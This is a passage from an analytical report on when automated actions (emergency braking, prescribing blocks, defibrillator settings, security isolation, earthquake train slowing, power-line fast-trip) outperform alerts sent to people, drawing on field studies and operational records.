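Researchers put many attacks into a simulation because otherwise they would have almost nothing to measure. Canale's two-day periods contain about 49 attacks a day on an organisation of 200 people. With 14 right isolations a day and 2 wrong ones, automatic isolation is worthwhile on average if a wrong one does less than seven times the harm that a right one prevents. If attacks were a hundred times rarer, about one every two days, and harmless activity stayed the same, there would still be 2 wrong isolations a day but only one right isolation a week. Isolation would then be worthwhile only if a right one prevented more than 14 times the harm that a wrong one did.

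The same adjustment applies to the Amazon agent. In its test, where 60% of the cases were real incidents, about 84% of the alerts it accepted were true. In the first worked example, where 99 of roughly 1,100 alerts are true, it would accept about 96 true alerts and 266 false ones, so its precision would fall to 27%. Real security teams often face a lower share of true alerts than that example assumes.

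Simulated records are also unusually complete. In Canale's organisation, every system keeps logs, and the software can nearly always link an event to the right person, device and service. Real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory came from a single source and lacked those links. Canale's detection systems found the test attackers' activity only once in those records while staying within 100 false alerts a day.

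The simulator does not account for how much disruption a wrong action causes. It counts isolating an engineer as one wrong action, whether the engineer was at lunch or halfway through restoring a payment system. It also leaves out how staff would respond to repeated mistakes. After the third wrong isolation in a week, they might demand exemptions or switch the feature off. An organisation can estimate how disruptive an interruption would be from its own past outages, but it can only learn how its staff react by running the system.

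## Field studies that compare automatic action with warnings to people

Car makers and hospitals have used automatic responses on real people for years, and some researchers have included a comparison group. Studies of cars can compare a system that acts automatically with one that only warns the driver. Medical studies have compared a firm block with an ordinary alert, quick with slow versions of the same automatic treatment, and wards that have an alert with wards that don't.

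### Emergency braking and warnings alone

A forward collision warning sounds or flashes when a car is about to hit the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react. Most cars that brake automatically also give the warning, so studies usually compare cars that only warn the driver with cars that warn and then brake. Typically a learned model recognises the vehicle ahead in a camera image, and a fixed rule based on distance and closing speed determines when to brake. The crash studies measure only the combined effect of the model and the rule.

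*Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) compared police-reported crashes in 22 US states between 2010 and 2014. Cicchino works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. Most of the comparisons were between cars of the same model whose buyers had or had not paid for the optional system. The exception was a Volvo system that braked at up to 19 mph without warning the driver first. It was standard equipment, so Cicchino compared those Volvos with similar luxury cars from other makers.

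| Change in crash rate | Warning only | Low-speed braking, no warning | Warning and braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car runs into the vehicle ahead | −27% | −43% | −50% |
| Same, with injuries | −20% | −45% | −56% |
| Another vehicle runs into the car from behind | −13% | −12% | +20% |

People who pay extra for a safety feature may drive more carefully than people who don't, although Cicchino adjusted for driver characteristics and location. Nearly all the cars with optional systems also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. According to IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016), adaptive cruise control may account for some of the benefit. But both the warning-only cars and the braking cars usually had it, so it is less of a problem when comparing the two.

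The bottom row of the table deserves more attention than it usually gets. Suppose a group of cars with neither system would have run into 100 vehicles and had 100 vehicles run into them. Warnings alone would prevent 27 of the first kind of crash and 13 of the second, or 40 in all. Warnings with braking would prevent 50 of the first kind but add 20 of the second, a net reduction of 30, so by this count warnings alone did better.

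That is probably too harsh on automatic braking. The Volvos braked automatically and had fewer vehicles run into them, so the 20% increase may have another cause. Automatic braking also had a much larger effect on injuries in the crashes it is meant to prevent. If sudden braking is the cause, the problem should shrink as more of the cars behind brake automatically too. IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) reports a similar effect at junctions where cameras make drivers stop more suddenly.

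In the largest comparison, *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Aukema, Berman and colleagues linked data on 47 million vehicles to police reports from 13 states. The study was part of PARTS, a partnership in which car makers share data with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The researchers estimated that warnings combined with automatic braking cut front-to-rear crashes by 49%, while warnings alone cut them by 16%. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 53% and 19%.

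The researchers didn't know how far each car had travelled. As a substitute, they counted how often other vehicles ran into it from behind, on the assumption that the feature under study doesn't affect this. They then compared the ratio of the two kinds of crash in cars with and without the feature. If $R_a$ is the relative rate of running into the vehicle ahead and $R_b$ is the relative rate at which others run into the car, the study measures

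$$\frac{R_a}{R_b}$$

and treats $R_b$ as 1. For warning and braking, the measured ratio was 0.51. If Cicchino's 20% increase also applied to these cars, $R_a$ would be $0.51 \times 1.20 = 0.61$, a reduction of 39% instead of 49%. For warnings alone, it would be $0.84 \times 0.87 = 0.73$, a reduction of 27% instead of 16%. Braking would still be ahead, but by 12 percentage points instead of 33. Cicchino's own 50% figure doesn't have this weakness, because it counts crashes per year of insurance. Aukema and colleagues listed unintended consequences of this sort as a subject for later work.

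Later PARTS reports can't compare automatic braking with a warning alone because too few new cars have only the warning. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) instead compares cars that have automatic braking with cars that have neither system. It found that the reduction in front-to-rear crashes grew from 46% in the 2015–2017 models to 52% in the 2021–2023 models. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) puts the reduction at 55.3% for crashes with at least moderate injuries. Automatic braking seems to be improving, but the evidence that it works better than a warning comes from older cars.

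Systems that help drivers stay in lane show a similar pattern, with smaller effects. In the study by Aukema and colleagues, a warning alone had no clear effect on crashes in which a single car left the road, but adding automatic steering reduced these crashes by 8%. The researchers cite evidence that drivers may switch lane systems off about half the time, which would make both versions less effective.

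### Where warnings did as well as braking

Heavy lorries are the main exception, because in this study warnings alone reduced crashes at least as much as automatic braking did. *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems* (Teoh, 2021) used video and mileage records from lorries on US motorways, covering about 2,000 crashes in more than 2 billion miles at 62 companies. Warnings alone cut rear-end crashes by 44%, and automatic braking cut them by 41%. Warnings alone cut all crashes serious enough to report to the police by 22%, and automatic braking cut them by 12%.

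According to IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020), the explanation could lie in the drivers, the way they drive, or the systems each company had bought. Inagaki and Sheridan's calculation, described earlier, helps assess the first possibility. In their model, the number of crashes prevented by warnings equals the number prevented by automatic braking multiplied by the share of warnings that drivers respond to in time. Dividing the crash reduction from warnings by the reduction from automatic braking therefore gives a rough estimate of that share, which is 54% for Cicchino's cars and about 100% for the lorries.

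The second figure is too favorable to be literally true, since drivers can't respond to every warning. But professional drivers who sit above the traffic and expect their employer to review the video might well respond more often than the average motorist. If so, the case for automatic action depends on who would otherwise respond as well as on how little time there is. Extra time wouldn't explain the difference, because lorry drivers have no more time than car drivers and need a longer distance to stop.

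In *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes*, Cicchino (2023) found that automatic emergency braking reduced pickup trucks' risk of running into another vehicle by 34%. Warnings had no clear effect on the total number of these crashes in the main analysis, but they reduced the risk of a crash with injuries by 22%. A driver warned too late to stop may still slow down enough to make the crash less serious.

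### False braking

Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2018), in *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems*, recorded every automatic braking event in 1,021 Cadillacs over a year and nearly 12 million miles. The system braked by itself or strengthened the driver's own emergency braking about once every 10,000 miles. In 44% of the cars, it never did either.

Just over half of the events happened at 10 mph or less and lasted no more than 0.08 seconds, so many drivers may not have felt them. When the system braked by itself in the longer and faster events, it reduced speed by only 0.5 mph on average. In ten events it both braked by itself and strengthened the driver's braking, reducing speed by an average of 16.2 mph. Those ten events accounted for 19% of the system's total speed reduction in the longer and faster events.

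The researchers couldn't directly observe whether each event was justified, so they looked for places where the system braked repeatedly, which might indicate that it was reacting to a bridge or a sign. They found 55 such places, mostly driveways and car parks, and no place where two different cars had braked. This is reassuring about fixed objects, but the method wouldn't detect braking for shadows or for a car in the next lane.

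By April 2024, NHTSA had received 2,876 complaints about unexpected braking in around 3 million Hondas (Carrier Management, 2024). There were also reports of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be connected. A separate NHTSA investigation of 295,125 other Hondas lists 475 incidents and three crashes. Lorry drivers have described systems that braked for a guardrail on a bend or the shadow of a bridge, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. In some complaints about one make, the lorry came to a complete stop in its lane.

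Cicchino estimated that warning and braking on every vehicle could have prevented almost a million US crashes in 2014. With about 260 million vehicles on the road, the share for 3 million Hondas would be roughly 11,000 crashes a year, and braking would prevent about 5,000 more of these than a warning alone. Even if drivers reported only one false-braking crash in 50, the 47 reports would represent about 2,400 crashes over several years. On this rough count, false braking causes far fewer crashes than the additional ones braking prevents.

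Complaints capture only the most obvious harm. A driver whose car brakes hard for a real obstacle and is then hit from behind has no reason to complain of a false alarm. If the 20% increase in Cicchino's study is real and braking caused it, the same 3 million cars would have several thousand extra crashes of that kind each year. Neither the complaints nor the Cadillac data can rule this out.

### The disputed US braking rule

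In May 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule requiring automatic braking and collision warnings on all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amended the rule slightly that November. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that a car must be able to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and must recognise pedestrians by day and in the dark.

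A car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, so stopping from 62 mph takes about six times the distance needed at 25 mph. At higher speeds, the system has to decide whether to brake while the obstacle is much further away and the driver may still be planning to steer around it. A stricter requirement for avoiding crashes can therefore increase false braking unless the detector also improves. The car makers' association has sued to block the rule. Its president argued that cars built to the current standard would brake unpredictably and confuse drivers, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

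On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which 2025 models had trouble at high speeds and in poor light, and that safety campaigners called the delay unnecessary. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a new one, although some coverage has described the proposed extension as already in force.

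### A prescribing block that delayed treatment

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can strengthen its effect enough to cause serious bleeding. Hospital software has long displayed an alert when a doctor orders both, but doctors override most such alerts. In a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals between August 2006 and February 2007, Brian Strom's team at the University of Pennsylvania assigned 1,981 clinicians to either the usual practice or a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order in almost all circumstances. A fixed rule about the two drugs triggered the block, with no prediction involved.

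The team counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57.2% of the alerts in the group with the block and 13.5% in the other group, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. There were 342 alerts in all. Based on these figures, the block stopped about 85 more orders than the usual practice would have.

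The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs (immediately, according to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*). None of them came to harm.

The trial didn't measure how many of the 85 stopped orders would have caused serious bleeding, so it can't show whether four delays were too many. If one in 100 would have, the block prevented about one serious bleed but caused four delays, any of which could have gone badly. If one in ten would have, it prevented eight or nine, and stopping the trial may have been a mistake. The ethics board had evidence of the delays but not of the bleeds that were prevented. That doesn't make its decision wrong, since it had to protect the patients in the trial, but any organisation that reviews an automatic block by its complaints will also see the harm the block causes and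 miss the harm it prevents.

The rule detected the drug combination almost perfectly because the software had an exact record of what the doctor had ordered. But the software had no information on whether the patient needed both drugs anyway. The benign triggers at the Illinois supercomputing centre were similarly correct matches. A more accurate detector would not have helped the four patients, because they needed a doctor who could get past the block quickly.

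*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested a gentler alert, which required clinicians to respond before they could prescribe warfarin together with certain painkillers. It changed prescribing no more than the ordinary commercial alert did, so requiring a response evidently didn't lead more clinicians to reconsider.

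### Small changes to a defibrillator's trigger

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and treats a dangerously fast rhythm with rapid electrical pulses or a shock. It has to act without human review because the patient may be unconscious within seconds. But a fast heartbeat can also come from exercise or from a rhythm that isn't life-threatening, and treatment in those cases is unpleasant for the patient and possibly dangerous.

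*Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming* (Moss et al., 2012) reports MADIT-RIT, a trial that randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three ICD settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. All three settings used fixed rules based mainly on heart rate and how long it lasted.

| | Usual settings | Higher threshold | Longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment at 170–199 beats a minute | after 2.5 s | none | after 60 s |
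| Treatment at 200–249 beats a minute | after 1 s | after 2.5 s | after 12 s |
| Treatment at 250 or more | after 1 s | after 2.5 s | after 2.5 s |
| Patients who had inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Patients who died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

Both changes cut inappropriate treatment by about three-quarters or more. Fewer patients also died, even though treating dangerous rhythms too late or not at all could have caused more deaths. There were 34 deaths with the quicker settings, 16 with the higher threshold and 21 with the longer delay. The reduction was statistically significant for the higher threshold and narrowly missed significance for the longer delay. Because these numbers are small, the halving of mortality could be an overestimate, but the trial found no evidence that the quicker settings saved lives.

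The share of patients who had *appropriate* treatment also fell, from 22% with the usual settings to 9% and 6%. Deaths did not rise, so many of the treatments that doctors had classed as appropriate must have been unnecessary, because the rhythm was of a dangerous type but would have stopped by itself. The usual settings therefore reflected too high a value for $B$, the benefit of acting on a true alert in the expected-value rule, as well as too high a probability that the alert was true.

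A delay works here because it filters out some of the episodes a reviewer would otherwise have to screen. Episodes that end within a minute never trigger treatment, so those that remain are much more likely to need it. The delay is a minute at a heart rate of 180 and 2.5 seconds at 260, because the danger of waiting rises steeply with the rate.

The result is relevant to any automatic response whose threshold somebody chose by habit. Canale's security simulation produced too few isolations to show which of its two thresholds was better, and MADIT-RIT needed 1,500 patients to show that the settings in ordinary use triggered treatment too readily. An organisation with a few dozen automatic actions a year won't learn from its own records whether its threshold is right. It could pool its data with other users of the same product, or the vendor could run the comparison across its customers.

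### Hospital alerts that people screen

Alerts that a patient is getting worse usually leave hours to respond. Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied a system at Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California. A statistical model, fitted to records of earlier hospital stays, estimated the risk that a patient outside intensive care would deteriorate within 12 hours. Its alerts went first to nurses at a remote centre, who read the patient's record and contacted the hospital's rapid-response team if the alert seemed to need action.

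The hospitals adopted the system one after another between August 2016 and February 2019. In hospitals where the system wasn't yet running, the model calculated scores without showing them to staff, so the researchers could compare patients who had reached the same threshold with and without the system. The group with the system included about 15,500 hospital stays, and the comparison group included 28,500. After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, patients in the group with the system were 16% less likely to die within 30 days of the alert.

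This is good evidence for the programme as a whole, though the hospitals weren't randomised and care may have improved for other reasons during the rollout. It is weaker evidence for human screening in particular, because every hospital with the system got the model, the remote nurses and an organised response together, and nobody tested sending the alerts directly to the ward. The argument for having nurses screen the alerts is that a few minutes' delay matters little when the warning comes hours ahead, and that screening spares busy ward staff the false positives that, in the laboratory, made people slow to respond to true alarms.

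Newer trials send the alert directly to the people treating the patient. Rossetti and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, randomised 74 hospital units in two US health systems, covering about 61,000 hospital stays. Their learned model scores patients using signs of concern in the way nurses keep records, such as extra checks of vital signs. Patients in units where staff could see the score had a 36% lower risk of death at any given time during their stay. Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by 25%. Some of those transfers probably saved lives and others may have used beds without benefit, but the two can't be separated using the trial's results.

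The model in that trial is an unusual detector because its inputs are mostly the behaviour of experienced people. It may work largely by alerting doctors to a nurse's concern sooner than they would otherwise have heard of it.

A simple rule can also do well. Arabi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, tested alerts for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The alert used a standard score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, and the wards switched it on in random order. Among about 60,000 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert, close to the figure from Escobar's much more complex system. The populations and measures differ, so the two figures can't be used to rank the detectors, but they suggest that a good share of the benefit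 comes from getting a competent person to the bedside.

None of these hospital systems started a treatment by itself. The trials show that an alert followed by a human decision can be better than no alert. They did not directly compare alerts with automatic treatment, so a lower death rate with an AI alert is not a reason to let the same model order the drugs.

### Why automation helped in some cases and did harm in others

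| | Time to respond | Undoing a wrong action | Quality of the trigger | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | About a second | The brakes release quickly, but a crash is permanent | Good for cars ahead, weaker for other vehicles | Rarely needed |
| Prescribing block | Minutes to hours | Staff can lift the block, but the lost time may matter | Exact about the drugs, with no information on the patient's need | Needed urgently, and too slow for four patients |
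| Defibrillator | Seconds to a minute | A shock is permanent | Poor with the usual settings, much better with a delay | None during an episode |
| Hospital alerts | Hours | A wrong call costs staff time | Moderate | The clinician decides each case |

The most obvious difference between these cases is the time available to act. It explains why nobody proposes sending emergency braking alerts to a remote reviewer, but it doesn't fully explain the results. The lorry drivers had about as little time as the car drivers and did as well with a warning. The defibrillator has to be automatic, yet the quickest settings did worst. A short window is a reason to let the machine act, but it is little help in deciding how soon within that window the machine should act.

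Even within one product, the trigger works better in some conditions than in others. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) found that braking and warning systems cut crashes into other cars by 53%, but crashes into lorries by 38% and into motorcycles by 41%. Aukema and colleagues found a reduction of 50% in daylight, 42% in the dark and 34% on bends. A single average would hide these differences, so an organisation that automates a response should want the same breakdown for its own unusual cases. It might let the system act in some conditions and only warn in others.

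Reversibility seems to depend less on whether somebody can undo the action than on how long it lasts if nobody does. Most of the Cadillacs' braking events ended before the driver could have objected. The prescribing block stayed in place until a clinician found a way around it, a long delay for a patient who needs an antibiotic immediately. Isolating a computer is much more like the block than the braking, because it lasts until someone lifts it, which may take a while at night.

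This makes the route for exceptions the factor I would expect designers to underrate, if only because it matters in so few cases.

A braking system needs almost no exceptions because drivers hardly ever have a good reason to hit the car in front, but doctors can have good reasons to prescribe a risky combination of drugs, and engineers to run strange commands on a dozen servers during an outage. A system that blocks such actions needs an override that works fast enough for the emergency. For containment, that could mean a person on call who can restore access within minutes, or an isolation that expires unless somebody renews it. Before switching the automation on, a team can test this by isolating a volunteer's computer at night and timing how long the volunteer takes to regain access.

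## Records of alert systems in daily operation

Most organisations that run an alert system have only records kept for another purpose, such as a security team's log or a school system's answer to a city council. They have no comparison group like those in the studies of cars and hospitals. The records provide a good count of alerts but undercount misses, because an event that nobody noticed leaves no entry.

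### What security analysts mean by a false positive

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) draws on a survey of 20 security practitioners and interviews with 21 at seven security operations centres. The 99% figure is one interviewee's estimate for alerts at a single centre, not a measurement of the industry. The researchers found that the figure mostly referred to benign triggers, where a rule correctly matches harmless activity. Analysts tended to use "false alarm" only for alerts with no security event behind them.

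One interviewee had a client that sold a product called a "drop table", apparently a folding side table. The same words are a database command that deletes a table of data, and attackers try to insert such commands into websites. Every sale therefore set off an alert, and the team could not disable the rule without losing protection against real attacks. Another team investigated a large volume of unusual traffic that turned out to come from a newly installed security tool. The network staff at the next desks knew nothing about it. A more accurate detector would not have helped much in either case, because the analysts lacked a fact about the business.

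Ten survey participants estimated how many of the alerts they handled were real. One estimated 1 in 100 and another 50 in 200. Under the expected-value rule, acting on every alert at the first participant's centre would be worthwhile only if the benefit of a right action were more than 99 times the harm of a wrong one. At the second participant's centre, the benefit would have to be more than three times the harm.

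Alahmadi and colleagues report that most security operations centres avoid automatic decisions that could disrupt the business, because they distrust the alerts. Target's security product could have deleted the malware automatically in the 2013 breach, but staff had disabled that function. The disruptions that staff avoided by leaving it off are much harder to identify than the breach it might have stopped.

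Incentives also affect what analysts do with a doubtful alert. Teams that monitor other companies' networks tend to pass it on, for fear of looking incompetent or incurring a fine, while centres that judge analysts by the number of cases they close encourage them to close it. Managers chose whom to invite to the study, which may have skewed the sample. Only two survey participants used tools based on machine learning, so the study is best read as a history of the work before language models arrived.

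### Automatic blocking at the Illinois centre

The alert log of the Illinois supercomputing centre is a rare record of automatic action in ordinary use. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the centre's router automatically handled 6.5 million of 14.4 million alerts, mostly by blocking the outside address. The centre had designed the rules to block only what matched a high-confidence pattern. Even so, Yang and colleagues classified about 2.5 million of the automatically handled alerts, or 39%, as benign triggers.

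Some of these came from security firms that the centre had hired to scan its network, so blocking them did little harm beyond disrupting a test. The "attacker" active on the most days, 573, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the router and had not properly documented. A 39% error rate may be acceptable for blocking outside addresses, though it would be intolerable for shutting down servers. To judge whether it is acceptable, the centre would need to know how many legitimate researchers lost access and for how long, but the study counts only alerts.

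After the automatic blocking, about 13,800 alerts a day remained for a team of nine. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 1,150 hours of work a day. The team therefore could not have reviewed every alert, whatever the centre's policy was, and the centre had to choose between automatic blocking and leaving most alerts unread.

In the November 2021 break-in, the first alert came at 3:44 a.m. and an analyst cut off the server at 7:11, almost three and a half hours later. Over two decades of incidents, more attacks began outside working hours than within them, but discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning and were least common on Sundays. In the notation used earlier, $t$ is much longer at night, which strengthens the case for automatic containment then. But engineers also do emergency repairs at night, as in the opening example, so $p$ may be lower then. A centre could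 estimate both from its own log before setting a different rule for the night shift.

The log covers only network alerts. Nearly a quarter of them have no known explanation, and some of those may belong to undiscovered attacks. Of the four successful attacks that the network alerts did not reveal, account holders noticed two, and other people or tools found the other two.

### Evidence on AI screening from working centres

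Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI alert screening, published up to early 2026, and graded each by the source of its evidence. Only a few had tested a system in a working security centre. Among those, one system cut false positives by 53% and another cut analysts' workload by about 90%. A co-author of the survey led the study that reported the 53% cut, which did not follow the system over time.

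Vendors' figures need more caution. Microsoft ran a randomised trial of its own security assistant with 149 novice analysts and reported that those using it worked 26% faster and were 7% more accurate than those without it. Participants knew whether they had the assistant, and no independent group has repeated the trial. The trial also covered only beginners doing set tasks, so even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence on whether the assistant should isolate a computer.

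The survey also describes a ten-month study in which 45 analysts at one organisation could consult GPT-4 during their work. They sent it 3,090 queries, or about seven per analyst per month, most often for help with understanding or writing commands. These analysts used the model for reference, so knowing that a team uses AI can reveal very little about who makes the decisions. Current models are far more capable, and analysts may well rely on them more.

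Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support full autonomy for critical security decisions. I think this reflects a lack of evidence more than a record of failure, since so few organisations have published their results from trying full autonomy.

Improving the rules that generate alerts may take fewer resources than improving the model. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules create much more work if they repeat an alert for the same activity or don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Rules that match very general signs of malicious activity also create more work, although engineers write them that way to catch more attacks. A working security centre that applied these lessons reduced its workload without losing coverage.

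### Weapon scanners in Baltimore city schools

Baltimore's school system uses Evolv scanners at the entrances of 27 high schools. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, officials told a city council committee that the scanners process about 14,000 entries each morning and raise an alert on roughly 30% of them. Nearly all the alerts are for things like laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the year of the hearing.

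That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or 156 at each school. Over a 180-day school year, staff would check about 750,000 alerts without finding a weapon. If each check takes half a minute, staff at each school spend a total of 78 minutes on them every morning. If the 27 schools together found one weapon a year, each school would find one about every 27 years, so many of the people doing the checks would never see a true alert.

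True alerts in Baltimore are thousands of times rarer than the targets that people often missed in the laboratory searches described earlier. The checkers have the advantage of being able to open the bag. But a checker who finds a laptop has an explanation for the alert and a queue of students waiting, so they have little reason to look under the laptop for a knife. Schools could test for this as airports do, by having staff occasionally carry a dummy weapon through the entrance.

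The school system's chief of staff suggested that the scanners deter students from bringing weapons. It is also possible that few students would have brought one anyway, or that the scanners missed some. Nobody can tell from the figures which explanation is right, because the number of weapons that passed through is unknown. Staff who searched 30% of bags at random would search about 30% of the bags containing weapons. A scanner that alerts on 30% of entries therefore helps staff choose which bags to search only if it flags a higher share of the bags containing weapons.

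Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife through an Evolv scanner and, according to police, later stabbed a classmate. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports that a 2024 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission barred Evolv from making unsupported claims. It also reports that an Evolv system led staff to a loaded gun in a student's backpack. ZeroEyes, which looks for guns in camera footage, says it has identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns". Precision can't be calculated from that count because it combines fake and real guns and omits false alerts.

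A false alert in Baltimore's city schools usually leads to a short delay and a bag search for the student, unlike the false weapon alert at Kenwood High School, which is in the separate county system. The burden still grows as searches are repeated each day, and the same students may be searched every morning because they carry the same laptops.

### Slowing trains before the ground shakes

ShakeAlert, run by the US Geological Survey (USGS), detects earthquakes on the US West Coast and sends warnings that can arrive before the shaking, because electronic signals travel faster than seismic waves. Places far from the earthquake get the most warning, and those directly above it may get none.

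At BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, an alarm bell used to ring in the control centre when trackside sensors detected strong shaking, and supervisors decided whether to radio the drivers to stop. In 2011 BART made the initial braking automatic, and in 2012 it added signals from distant seismic stations. BART quoted its systems manager as saying that trains would now brake "without anybody having to think".

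BART trains now slow automatically when the computer calculates a shaking intensity above IV on the Mercalli scale, which measures how strongly people feel an earthquake. BART's *Earthquake Safety* gives a warning time of up to 50 seconds for the most distant earthquakes. A train travelling at 70 mph takes about 20 seconds to slow to 27 mph, losing roughly 2 mph each second. If the warning came 20 seconds ahead and a supervisor needed 15 seconds to hear the bell, decide and reach the driver, the train would still be travelling at about 59 mph when the shaking arrived, with almost five times the energy it has at 27 mph.

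The automatic action is also mild. Under the 2012 procedure, the computer applied normal braking, and supervisors then made the less urgent decision of whether trains should stop completely. Trains usually waited five minutes, then moved slowly while drivers looked for damage. Metrolink, the commuter railway around Los Angeles, has similarly connected ShakeAlert to its train controls, which can slow or stop trains, according to Cal OES's *ShakeAlert® Earthquake Early Warning in Rail Systems* (2022).

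Hoodline's *East Bay Quake Jolts Commute as BART Slows Systemwide* (2026) reports that a real earthquake on 2 February 2026 caused delays of up to 20 minutes across the BART network while staff inspected the tracks. A false alert that led to the same inspections would presumably cause similar delays. A study quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2019) found that an emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant costs more than $250 million, and judged that such a plant probably shouldn't shut down on a seismic warning. $C$ is therefore vastly different for a rail network and a nuclear plant, even when the warning is the same.

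The benefit to trains is harder to establish. Informed Infrastructure's *Earthquake Early Warning* describes BART trains slowing automatically for a small Oakland earthquake in 2015. The warning system gave eight seconds' notice of the larger Napa earthquake in 2014, but that was at 3:20 a.m., when no trains were running. The system is not known to have prevented a derailment in either earthquake, so the case for it still depends on what engineers expect in a much larger one.

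### How often ShakeAlert is wrong

How often an alert system is wrong depends heavily on what counts as wrong. *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) covers the 95 events that reached the magnitude for public alerts between October 2019 and September 2023. Under the system's own rules, seven counted as false. One of these was not an earthquake, and the other six were real earthquakes that the system had placed too far from their true location.

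Precision was about 99% when counted by earthquake. It is much lower at a single location, because a real earthquake may trigger a warning where the ground hardly moves. Sarah Minson of the USGS and colleagues calculated that a typical California location feels an earthquake about twice a decade. A system sensitive enough to have a good chance of warning of both would also give about four false warnings, a precision of one in three, according to PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms*. Slowing trains is worthwhile at that precision if a slowdown in a real earthquake saves, on average, more than twice the cost of a false one.

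The number of misses also depends on how a miss is defined. Lux and colleagues list three earthquakes that the system badly mislocated and four for which it produced no result. For the same period, the Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* counts 12 missed earthquakes, including five whose magnitude the system underestimated. It adds that warnings sent to phones through the federal alert system often arrived after the shaking had started. Almost everyone who keeps these records also runs or promotes the system, although outsiders can easily verify that an earthquake happened.

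On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued a false alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. Phones sounded as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) explains that the software had misread signals from five stations. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres, one had a faulty seismometer, and one picked up local noise.

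Three of the five stations shared one fault, so their signals were not independent evidence of an earthquake. The system's safeguards against this kind of false signal proved insufficient. An automatic summary that ShakeAlert (2025) published five minutes after the alert lists no reporting stations within 100 km of the supposed earthquake. Shaking reaches the nearest stations first, so the lack of reports from them could have been a useful warning, unless the communications fault had cut them off too.

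A person could hardly have made that check in time. The summary predicted that strong waves would reach Carson City about 7 seconds after the alert and Reno after about 12. Any further check has to be automatic and almost instant. The USGS says it is changing the software while keeping its speed.

An official told Reuters that the false Nevada report was probably the agency's first completely bogus earthquake report, according to KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*. Lux's count includes one event that was not an earthquake, which suggests that the detector had made such a mistake before, perhaps without setting off phones. The state's MyShake app had sent alerts for 194 earthquakes by June 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *California’s earthquake warning system notified over one million people*, so reports of earthquakes that never happened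 remain rare.

Other mistakes came from elsewhere in the system. In October 2023, a time-zone error sent out a test alert at 3:19 a.m. instead of 10:19, waking people. In March 2026, the automatic listings showed several small earthquakes that had not occurred (SFist, *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out*, 2026). They were listed at magnitudes between 3.2 and 3.8, below the 4.5 threshold for public alerts, and no phone alarms sounded.

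### Cutting power on a suspected fault

A branch falling on a power line can cause a fault that throws sparks into dry grass. Protective equipment normally waits briefly before cutting the power, so that a fuse closer to the fault can cut off a smaller area. If the equipment does cut the power, it may then switch the line back on to test whether the fault has cleared. In July 2021 the Californian utility PG&E began using "fast-trip" settings on lines in areas with high fire risk. These settings cut the power within about a tenth of a second, and it stays off until a crew has inspected the line.

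PG&E has reported that ignitions on these lines in 2022 were 68% below the average for 2018 to 2020. The settings were also involved in more than 2,000 outages that year. The company ran the programme and produced the figures, and a comparison with earlier years can't fully separate the effect of the settings from differences in weather. Some of the faults would have caused outages even without the settings, though for fewer customers.

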